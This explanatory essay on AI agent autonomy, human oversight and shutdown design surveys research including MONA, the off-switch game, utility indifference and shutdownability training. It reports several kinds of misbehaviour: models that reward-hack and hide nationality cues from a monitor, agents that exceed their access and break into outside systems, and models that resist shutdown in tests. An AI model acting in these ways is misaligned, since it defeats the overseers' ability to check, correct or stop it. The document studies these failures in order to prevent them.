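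Yudkowsky shows that a general planner without the power to act can still have great influence, since people may carry out its plans. He doesn't show that it would mislead them, and he said that no particular failure was certain. Whether a system misleads people depends partly on how it is trained. Language models trained on people's ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they probably want to hear. This unintended behavior comes from scoring answers by how people react to them, which is close to the problem Yudkowsky described. LawZero's Scientist AI is an attempt to avoid this problem by never rewarding a system for the effects of its answers.

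Language models also fit Karnofsky's two lines badly. Programmers can still leave out the action by leaving out the loop. But the same network produces both the plan and the explanation, so a user can't assume the explanation accurately describes how the model arrived at the plan.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. It defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy even if it can only use a calculator, while an agent with many tools has low autonomy if it asks its user before each step.

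They name their five levels after the user's role and illustrate them with a report on the economics of AI. Here are the levels applied to the blood-pressure check, with the same model and tools at every level.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Summarises readings or looks up side effects when asked | Plans and decides everything |
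| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan with the doctor and reads the record while the doctor examines the patient | Edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the review and asks which side effects matter most to this patient | Comment, pause it and ask for changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Reviews the case, picks a dose and asks for a signature | Approve or reject |
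| 5 | Observer | Changes the dose and orders the tablets | Read the log or press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits work that takes expertise and where mistakes are serious. Prescribing is work of this kind. They think level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions that do little damage if they are wrong. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that it may be justified in a closed environment such as a simulation, or where human involvement demonstrably makes the results worse.

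The idea of grading machines this way is much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to sort their own agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The framework adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

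But people don't agree on what full autonomy means. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, describes it as the ability to perform all tasks without oversight or control, and reports that no such agent is in operation yet. Feng and colleagues place an agent at the highest level of autonomy if it does a single task with no means for the user to take part, which a fairly simple agent could do.

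Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The certificate would lapse if the developer gave the agent new tools or put it in a new setting. To find the level, testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without human help. If it failed too many, they would try again with a person who only gave approvals, then with one who also gave advice, and so on until it succeeded.

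Such a test could reveal whether an approval is binding. The agent will get stuck in the first round if the pharmacy's system rejects any order without a doctor's signature, but it may carry on without one if it has only been instructed to ask. But even a binding approval may not reduce the risk much. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs a single click from its user to earn money is about as risky as one that needs none.

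### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They examined how handing over more control to AI agents affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, because an agent that needs less guidance can save its user more time and help with more kinds of task. But the risks to privacy, safety and security grow too, and they found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify these risks.

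One reason to prefer systems that only advise is that mistakes accumulate when a system acts on its own. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will get all of 50 steps right only about 60% of the time. A doctor can discard a wrong answer, but an agent may base its next ten steps on it. Another reason is security. As long as developers decide what code an agent can run, they can block some harms in advance, such as communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may find a way around these restrictions that the developers didn't foresee.

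Mitchell and colleagues also recall a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the alarm was false.

Some people favour full autonomy because it might teach researchers about human intelligence, or because they expect an autonomous AGI to help end hunger or climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that if anyone builds AGI, people should always keep some control over it. Their paper reviews products and earlier writing but doesn't measure harm, so it can't establish how quickly risk rises from one level of autonomy to the next. It also gives little reason to oppose narrow systems that act alone. A car's stability control brakes individual wheels without the driver's approval, because the driver would be too slow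 to help. Its autonomy is tolerable because its actions are few and engineers can test them thoroughly.

Developers of general agents often respond to risk by taking away some of the agents' autonomy. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who had worked on agents for customers or staff. Nineteen raised concerns about inaccuracy, which gets worse as errors build up over many steps, and eight worried that an agent would break the rules they had given it. One developer's agent had alarmed the company's security team by trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all the computer's files.

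The developers' remedies included human oversight, limits on what an agent could do, and tighter access to data. Lee and colleagues observe that these often restricted the qualities that made the products useful as agents, and that the developers could not reliably tell whether the remedies worked. All 35 developers worked for one company, but their products came from many teams.

### Training a system to look one step ahead

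An agent can also learn plans that nobody intended. Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards, which strengthen whatever behaviour earned them. That can include reward hacking, where the agent earns a high reward in a way the developers wouldn't want. An agent that works in several steps may learn to use an early step to make a later reward easier to get.

For example, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program, with a reward for each step. The rewards could be as follows, using made-up numbers.

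| First step | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct but trivial tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training compares total reward across steps, so it favours trivial tests that almost any program would pass. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training each step only on its own reward. Writing the tests then earns 0.9 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making them trivial.

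An agent trained like this would be short-sighted, so an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. If the overseer thought the thorough tests were worth an extra 0.2, training would favour them. This combination gives the method its full name, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent still takes steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

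Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments:

- In the first, a small Gemini model wrote tests and then a program, much as in the example. With ordinary training, it learned to write simple tests and got high scores, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, its measured scores were lower and its programs were better.
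- In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
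- In the third, a simple program moved blocks on a grid and earned a reward for pushing one into a hole. A camera ended the game when a block went in. A program that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view and collected the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one block, as intended.

In the loan experiment, a second model checked the rewritten applications and penalised any mention of nationality. It rarely found one, so the usual remedy, penalising bad behaviour that someone notices, would have failed. But the penalty didn't explain the hidden hints, because the first model still used them when the researchers once accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

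The overseer must judge a step without seeing what it led to. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model went on to make, the hints about nationality came back. This rules out an obvious way to make the overseer's judgements more accurate.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. A model can still flatter a user in one reply, or write a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. It also has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good. Because MONA only changes what training rewards, it can't guarantee that a model won't follow a harmful plan it learned elsewhere.

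The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Giving up such moves would be pointless in Go, where the rules determine exactly who has won, but it makes more sense for a general agent whose success is hard to measure. Even for general agents, the researchers didn't recommend MONA in early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and correct cheating by the systems of that time. Their experiments were also small, with only two steps in each of the language model tasks.

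### How much a person can check

Many agents ask for permission before they do something risky. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally did this for individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But when the agent showed users whole plans, they rejected 39% of them.

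Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the software asked the tester to approve a plainly dangerous command, which it would not really have run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated AI check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The tired testers stopped only six of the commands it let through, so the check and the testers together would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

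The company ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had been. Still, the catch rate was so low that it would have to rise a lot before approval counted as a strong safeguard. The result fits the experiment in which radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms, although that experiment tested trust in advice rather than fatigue.

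The company also has weaker evidence from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Many users also avoid approval requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

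Even a reviewer who never got tired could not check every action of a fast agent. If each action takes 30 seconds to check, one person can check 120 an hour. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour and would need three full-time reviewers. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in on them when he needs to. Four agents at that speed would take 1,440 actions an hour, and one reviewer could check a twelfth of them. If the reviewer chose actions at random and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones among them, the reviewer would stop about 1 in 90 of all dangerous actions.

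Developers can save the reviewer's attention for a few important decisions. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people think harder when they have something substantial to judge, although an agent may depart from an approved plan. Developers can also require approval only for actions with serious consequences, but Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise those actions. It is safer to have ordinary software apply a fixed rule, such as requiring a doctor's signature on every prescription. This works as long as there are few enough prescriptions for the doctor to read each one.

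A narrow tool is often easier to oversee than an agent, because a person can check its small answers one at a time. To judge one command from an agent, a person may need to know what the previous 50 did.

Replacing the person with an automated check saves time but makes safety depend on another AI system. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI, tested Anthropic's check with synthetic attacks. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be lower. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

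The company also described three actions by its own staff's agents that the check had stopped. One agent tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. Another asked for full administrative control of an account when its task was to set up read-only access to bills. The agents were trying to complete ordinary tasks by whatever route was available, and nobody was attacking them or had told them to do anything improper.

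### Agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues had written their warning the year before. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. Anthropic disclosed similar cases at the end of July. According to Anadolu Agency, three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests with faulty settings, and the first break-in was in April. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped a training run that month after an agent got round the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that other OpenAI agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

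These cases are strong evidence that general agents can go beyond what their developers have authorised, and that skilled companies can misjudge what an agent can reach. They are a poor guide to how often agents do this in ordinary work. Several of the agents were taking hacking tests, where the task was to break into computers, and the people who set up the tests were partly to blame.

The cases also don't count against a program that reads mammograms or forecasts the weather, because it has no tools for reaching another company's computers and doesn't run in a loop that would let it keep trying. But limiting the systems to a narrow subject would not have been enough to prevent these cases. A program that knew only how to find security flaws would be narrow, and it could still break into a hospital if somebody ran it in a loop with access to the internet.

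## Reliable shutdown

OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 when an agent got around the limits on its internet access. Supporters of narrow AI want people to be able to stop any system at any time. Cutting the power is enough to stop a program that reads mammograms. Since 2010, researchers have proposed several shutdown designs for general agents, but each fails in some circumstances.

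### What a reliable stop requires

People can rely on a stop only if six things are true:

1. The order reaches the system.
2. The system obeys promptly and stays off.
3. The system does nothing beforehand to prevent the order.
4. The system does nothing to bring the order about.
5. No copy of the system, and no program it started, keeps running.
6. The stopped state is safe.

Several of these conditions come from research on agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the philosopher Elliott Thornley's definition, under which an agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, also wanted the shutdown behaviour to carry over to any new system the agent builds. *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as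 shut down only when its subagents, the agents working for it, have stopped too. No company can meet the fifth condition for a model whose weights it has published, because it can't reach the copies.

The fourth condition guards against agents that want to be off, which may be less harmless than they sound. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that scores negatively for every moment it runs and zero when it is off. It would shut itself down at the first opportunity, which is fairly safe but not very useful. If its developers removed its ability to switch itself off, it might behave badly until they switched it off. Thorstad leaves this condition out of his own definition because he thinks an agent may be right to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

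The sixth condition depends on what the system was doing.

| System | What an abrupt stop does | What a safe stop takes |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-shape model | A biologist waits longer for a result | Ending the program |
| Insulin pump | Blood sugar rises, which can become dangerous within hours | A warning, and another source of insulin |
| Driverless car | Leaves the car stationary in a fast lane | Enough control to reach the hard shoulder |
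| Software that runs a hospital's records and alarms | Staff can't look up prescriptions or see who is getting worse | Paper records, and staff who have practised without the software |

An insulin pump that keeps running can be as dangerous as one that stops, because too much insulin can kill. A sensible design therefore separates the software that adjusts the dose from the pump itself. If someone stops the software, the pump returns to a slow rate that a doctor set in advance.

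If a hospital's staff have lost practice at working without the software, nobody will dare to shut it down, even if the off switch works.

### The off-switch game

A system that follows a plan may have a reason to disable its off switch, since most goals are easier to reach if it keeps running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) looks for conditions under which the system would do better leaving the switch alone. The paper assumes that the system's only aim is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is.

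The system is considering an action and has three choices. It can act without giving the person a say, switch itself off, or tell the person what it intends and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is to reorganise a company's files. There is a 90% chance that this helps, which is worth +10 to the person, and a 10% chance that it loses something important, which is worth −20. Being off is worth 0. The average results are:

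- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The system does better by waiting for the person's decision, even though it is fairly confident and nobody has told it to obey, because that decision carries information about whether the action is good. If the switch shut the system down at random, the system would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

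People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person blocks 30% of the good actions and allows 30% of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7, which is less than the 7 from acting at once. For an error rate *e*, waiting is worth 9 − 11*e*, which falls to 7 when *e* is 2/11, or about 18%. Above that rate, a system whose only goal is to help will bypass the person.

The limit depends heavily on how sure the system is.

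| System's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A system that is 99% sure it is right will override a person who is right 97% of the time. That would be reasonable if its confidence were justified, but people most need an off switch when the system is confident and wrong.

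Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a driverless car should sometimes ignore its passenger. If it is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, they say, showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. To model ordinary mistakes, they assume that people err more often when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the system might have, and finds that the system's choice depends on only five statistics.

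The game also assumes that asking places no burden on the person. In the example, waiting is worth only 2 more than acting, so the system would stop asking if the burden of the interruption exceeded 2. An agent that acts every ten seconds would soon reach that point.

The biggest assumption is that the system aims to do what is best for the person, which developers can't yet ensure. If an agent has learned some other goal, the person's decision gives it no information about how to reach that goal, so the agent loses its incentive to wait.

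### When the person and the system know different things

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works properly on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. The table gives the value of running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

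| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a person with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and should refuse, which gives 0. A person with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and should agree. The average result over the four equally likely cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

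The assistant can do better if it runs the older code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asks only about the newer code. The average is then (3 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So the best strategy is to bypass the person half the time, even though the assistant and the person want the same thing and the person never makes a mistake.

The assistant could fix this by saying which version the code is for. The person could then make the right choice in every case, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if a system can pass on everything it has observed, it never does worse by leaving the decision to the person. This is feasible for a narrow tool with a few inputs, but an agent that has read 10,000 documents can only give a summary. Garber and colleagues also show that the best strategy can involve deferring to the person less when communication is limited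 than when there is none.

Giving the person more information, or the system less, can also make the system less willing to wait. These results come from particular games, so they don't show how often this would happen in practice. But developers can't assume that a better-informed supervisor will always make a system more willing to wait.

### Utility indifference

Another approach is to make an agent indifferent to its off switch. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI if it turned against people. A capable AI could respond by taking control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong asked what would change if the AI didn't care whether the explosives went off.

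Soares and colleagues studied ways to make an agent shut down reliably when someone presses a button. Their agent gives every outcome a numerical score, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected score. The designers give it one scoring rule for ordinary work and another for after the button is pressed, when it is rewarded for shutting down properly. They then add enough to the second score to make the two equal. If the agent expects 100 from carrying on and 5 from shutting down, they add 95. Pressing the button then doesn't change the agent's expected score, so the agent has no reason to spend effort on preventing or causing a press.

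The first weakness is that an indifferent agent may not maintain its shutdown switch. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Utility indifference* says the agent should want to keep the switch working. But if the wire to the switch breaks and repairing it takes 1 point off the agent's score, the agent gets 99 with the repair and 100 without it, so it would leave the wire broken. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that these agents behave as if they were certain nobody would ever shut them down, so they would start a ten-year project even if they were almost sure to be shut down within a week.

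An indifferent agent may also have a reason to influence when people press the button. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news". Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. The agent expects 50 if nobody presses the button, so the top-up brings the score after a press to 50 too. If the agent arranges in advance for someone to press the button whenever the project is about to fail, the button stays unpressed only when the project succeeds. The expected score without a press then becomes 100, and the top-up rises to match. The agent now expects 100 instead of 50, even though the project is no more likely to succeed.

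The top-up itself has a problem, because it subtracts the score for shutting down. A LessWrong article, also called *Utility indifference*, reports that an argument by Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein has led people to consider one version flawed for this reason. Soares and colleagues found no proposal shown to meet all their conditions, and called the problem "wide-open".

Even a perfect formula for indifference would be hard to use today, because developers train a language model rather than specify its values directly. Thornley points out that the indifference proposals include no method for training an agent to have the utility function they describe.

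### Learning that ignores interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked on training directly. Their 2016 paper deals with an agent that learns from rewards while people sometimes interrupt it. As MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) explains, an agent that loses rewards through interruptions may learn to avoid them, for example by disabling the button. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the organisation that Karnofsky reviewed.)

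Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 6 for an indoor job and 10 for an outdoor job. Its operators interrupt half of its outdoor jobs because of traffic, and it gets no reward for those.

- A method called Sarsa values going outdoors by what the robot actually did next. The average is 5, which is less than 6, so the robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it.
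- A method called Q-learning values going outdoors by the best next step available, which is to finish the delivery. The value is 10, so the robot keeps going outdoors and the operators can keep interrupting it.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already "safely interruptible" in this sense, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They extended the result to an idealised agent that could learn any deterministic environment a computer can simulate.

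The method works because it treats an interruption as a change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in the world that the agent could learn to predict. As a result, the robot also learns nothing from its operators. When they stop it because the traffic is dangerous, it goes back out every time. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the system leaves the switch alone because it treats a press as information.

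The proof covers only what an agent learns from interruptions. A language model's training text includes descriptions of off switches, so an agent built on one could work out, without ever having been shut down, that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task. Developers also often train such agents with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the actions the agent actually took.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

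Thornley starts from a problem with making an agent indifferent to shutdown. Suppose an agent values stopping now and carrying on at exactly 50 each. If carrying on becomes slightly better, say 51, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown, and if stopping becomes slightly better, it has a reason to seek shutdown. The agent is therefore indifferent only when the two values are exactly equal, which will rarely be the case.

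He proposes an agent whose lack of preference doesn't depend on such a balance, and compares it to someone choosing ice cream. That person might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always pick mint with chips over plain mint. Mathematicians call such preferences incomplete. No set of scores can represent them, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips scored higher than plain mint.

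Thornley defines a trajectory as a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. His agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. By "no preference" he means only that the agent chooses between them at random.

This doesn't mean the agent would shut itself down at random in the middle of its work. In practice, actions rarely determine how long an agent will run and usually only make an early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, his agent compares actions as though it couldn't affect the probability of shutdown at any moment. Similarly, a person who is certain that nothing can change their chance of dying on a given day might still save for retirement but wouldn't pay for a bodyguard.

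Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so the agent would still protect itself from damage. For example, a robot of this type would wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing a road.

In his example of what can go wrong, an agent that aims to increase its user's bank balance can work or steal. It will earn another $100 if people don't shut it down early.

| | Total if shut down early | Total if not | Probability of early shutdown | Average total |
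|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 1% | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 99% | $3 |

Any sensible employee would work, but Thornley's agent ignores how its choice affects the probability of shutdown. It steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley accepts that such agents would be reckless. He replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to avoid theft. Developers would need to get only one simple property right at the first attempt, and could correct everything else later.

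His agents can also have a reason to manage the news. He expects this to matter little in practice, because doing so would usually require a sacrifice, and the agent would have no reason to sacrifice more to hide it. The proposal also assumes that resisting shutdown nearly always requires the agent to give something up. The theorem rules out sacrificing something for a longer life, so it wouldn't rule out resistance that required no sacrifice.

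Unlike utility indifference, the proposal comes with a training method. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, rewarded agents for doing well at a task but cut the reward each time they chose a length they had already chosen in the same series of 32 rounds. The agents couldn't tell what they had chosen in earlier rounds, so their best strategy was to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

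They used the method on simple agents that collect coins on a grid, and on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both language models learned to split their choices almost evenly between short and long trajectories. The researchers then gave these models 500 questions of a new kind, in which a model could accept a lower score at every length in return for a better chance of running longer.

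| | Qwen before training | Qwen after | Llama before training | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of questions on which this was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training clearly changed the models' behaviour on questions unlike those they had practised. But few people would call an off switch reliable if the agent had a 23% or 30% chance of interfering with it. The second row is more encouraging, though it describes only a model that always gives its most likely answer. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary scores, so the results are weak evidence of what a much more capable agent would do during real work.

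Thorstad objects that the proposal makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can choose between a short game with 1 coin and a long game with 10. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and collects 10 coins, while Thornley's agent chooses each game half the time and averages 5.5. If the long game had 1,000 coins, the loss would be far greater.

Cullen and colleagues report that their agents were 11% to 18% more useful than ordinary ones on new grids. But they measure usefulness by comparing an agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length, so both agents in the example would score 100%. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, which they plan to test. Thornley answers that agents seldom face such a clear choice of length, and that his agent would still make long-term investments. But the agent in the theft example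 doesn't face such a clear choice, and it earns $3 on average instead of $100.

The proposal also doesn't guarantee anything about other agents that the first one creates, as a reply in the discussion of the paper concedes. Exact copies would share the original's lack of preference. The reply adds that an agent of this kind wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide that it was creating different agents, so people would probably notice. This is a reason to expect the fifth condition to hold in most cases.

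### What tests have found

Since 2025, tests in artificial settings have found that some leading general-purpose agents don't always shut down when ordered to. How often they comply varies greatly with the model and the wording of the order. Researchers disagree about why agents sometimes don't comply.

One view is that the agents show the beginnings of a drive to survive, as the argument about persistent goals predicts. Another is that they were confused, because they were told to finish a task and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, and it wasn't clear enough which came first. Thorstad favours the second view. He reports that when researchers at Google DeepMind clarified the instructions, the models they tested stopped resisting. He also observes that most models in the largest study usually complied once told to. But some models in that study still resisted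 shutdown after the instructions were made clearer.

Thorstad also thinks the theory behind the first view overlooks how a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. The request is also evidence that continuing may be dangerous, as in the off-switch game. He concludes that the tests don't support the much stronger claim that agents would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. However, his reply depends on agents caring what people want, which is doubted by the researchers who worry about shutdown.

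Better tests could help settle this. If confusion is the cause, a clear order should work in any task and at any stage. If agents resist because they are pursuing a goal, they should be harder to stop when they have more to lose, however clear the order is. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that could test these predictions. The method inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded conversation in which an agent is doing a task. The agent can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check that the request carries the operator's genuine signature. The researchers record the check separately from the decision, so they can distinguish an agent that doubted the order from one that knew it was genuine and still refused.

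The reason an agent fails to stop matters for predicting what future agents will do, but it matters less to a person trying to stop one today. People who press a stop button are often in a hurry and may word their orders badly. An agent that stops only when the instructions are perfectly clear doesn't meet the second condition, even if self-preservation isn't the reason it keeps running.

### Proving that an off switch works

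Aguirre's hope of proving mathematically that a person can shut a system down is realistic for a small program. Suppose a stop program controls the power to a computer based on three yes-or-no values: whether someone is pressing the button, whether the program has recorded an earlier press, and whether someone has turned the reset key. An engineer can check all 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 combinations and confirm that a press always cuts the power, and that the power stays off until someone turns the key.

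A program with 100 such values has about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, far too many to check one by one. Engineers instead prove general statements about the code and use other software to check each step of the proof. One of the best-known examples is seL4, an operating system core that controls what other programs on a computer can do. In 2009, Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code did what its specification required. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the work took about 20 person-years. A stop program needs far less code than seL4, but a complete operating system such as Windows has tens of millions of lines.

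Engineers can also prove some properties of neural networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved several for networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. Later methods can handle larger networks, but they mostly prove simple properties, such as that a tiny change to a photograph won't change how the network labels it.

Language models are much larger, and it is hard even to say what an engineer should prove about them. Thornley points out that whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on what people want. An agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by doing good work is not. An engineer can state mathematically that the power goes off within a second, but nobody knows how to do the same for the requirement that the agent not manipulate anyone into leaving it on.

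A proof also holds only if its assumptions are true. Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware worked, that the compiler translated the C code correctly, and that about 600 lines of lower-level code had no errors. A proof about a stop program would similarly depend on the assumption that the switch it controls opens on command, but a switch's electrical contacts can weld together. The table shows how much a proof could help with each condition for a reliable stop.

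| Condition | What a proof about software can cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives | The program responds to every signal it receives | A cut cable or a flat battery |
| The system obeys | A short stop program sends the command to cut the power | A stuck switch |
| It doesn't prevent the order | The agent's software can't alter the stop program | The agent talks someone out of pressing the button |
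| It doesn't provoke the order | Very little | Why people press the button |
| Nothing keeps running | The computers that the proof describes | Copies on other computers |
| The stopped state is safe | A simple machine follows the right stopping sequence | Whether a hospital can manage without it |

The gaps in reliable shutdown are mostly ordinary engineering problems for a mammogram program on a hospital's own computer. A second switch and regular tests can deal with stuck contacts, and the program cannot persuade anyone or copy itself. With a general agent that has internet access, the gaps include persuasion and self-copying, which people most want to rule out.

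In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre asks the US government to fund a large programme to develop such proofs, so that engineers can establish whether a system has an off switch. He also wants the government to develop security features built into AI chips. A switch in the chip could cover part of what a software proof leaves out by stopping a copy of the system on any computer with such chips. Someone would still have to find the copy and send the order.

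## Whether narrow tools can take the place of general AI

A mammogram program is fairly easy to switch off, unlike a general agent with internet access. That favours narrow tools only if they can do most of what people want from AI. Aguirre argues that tools can, noting that some of the most capable systems are narrow and took little computing power to train. AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth. But GPT-4 is general, so Webb's remark supports a halt to building bigger models rather than a switch to narrow ones.

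### Narrow and general systems on the same task

Mathematics offers a fairly clean comparison between narrow and general AI. In 2024, DeepMind tried two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. They solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score. But people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the programs spent up to three days on some of them, while contestants get nine hours in all. In 2025, a version of Gemini, DeepMind's general model, solved five problems in plain English within the time limit, and the contest's markers confirmed its gold-medal score. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general model, but former medallists recruited by the company marked its answers.

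Claims about new mathematics need more care, because there are no known answers to check them against. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he hadn't known about, and the executive withdrew the claim.

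A result in January 2026 held up better. GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a specialised program from the company Harmonic, together solved Erdős problem 728. Aristotle produced a formal proof, which ordinary software can check line by line. The specialised program was still useful alongside the general model because such a proof is much easier to trust than a page of plausible argument.

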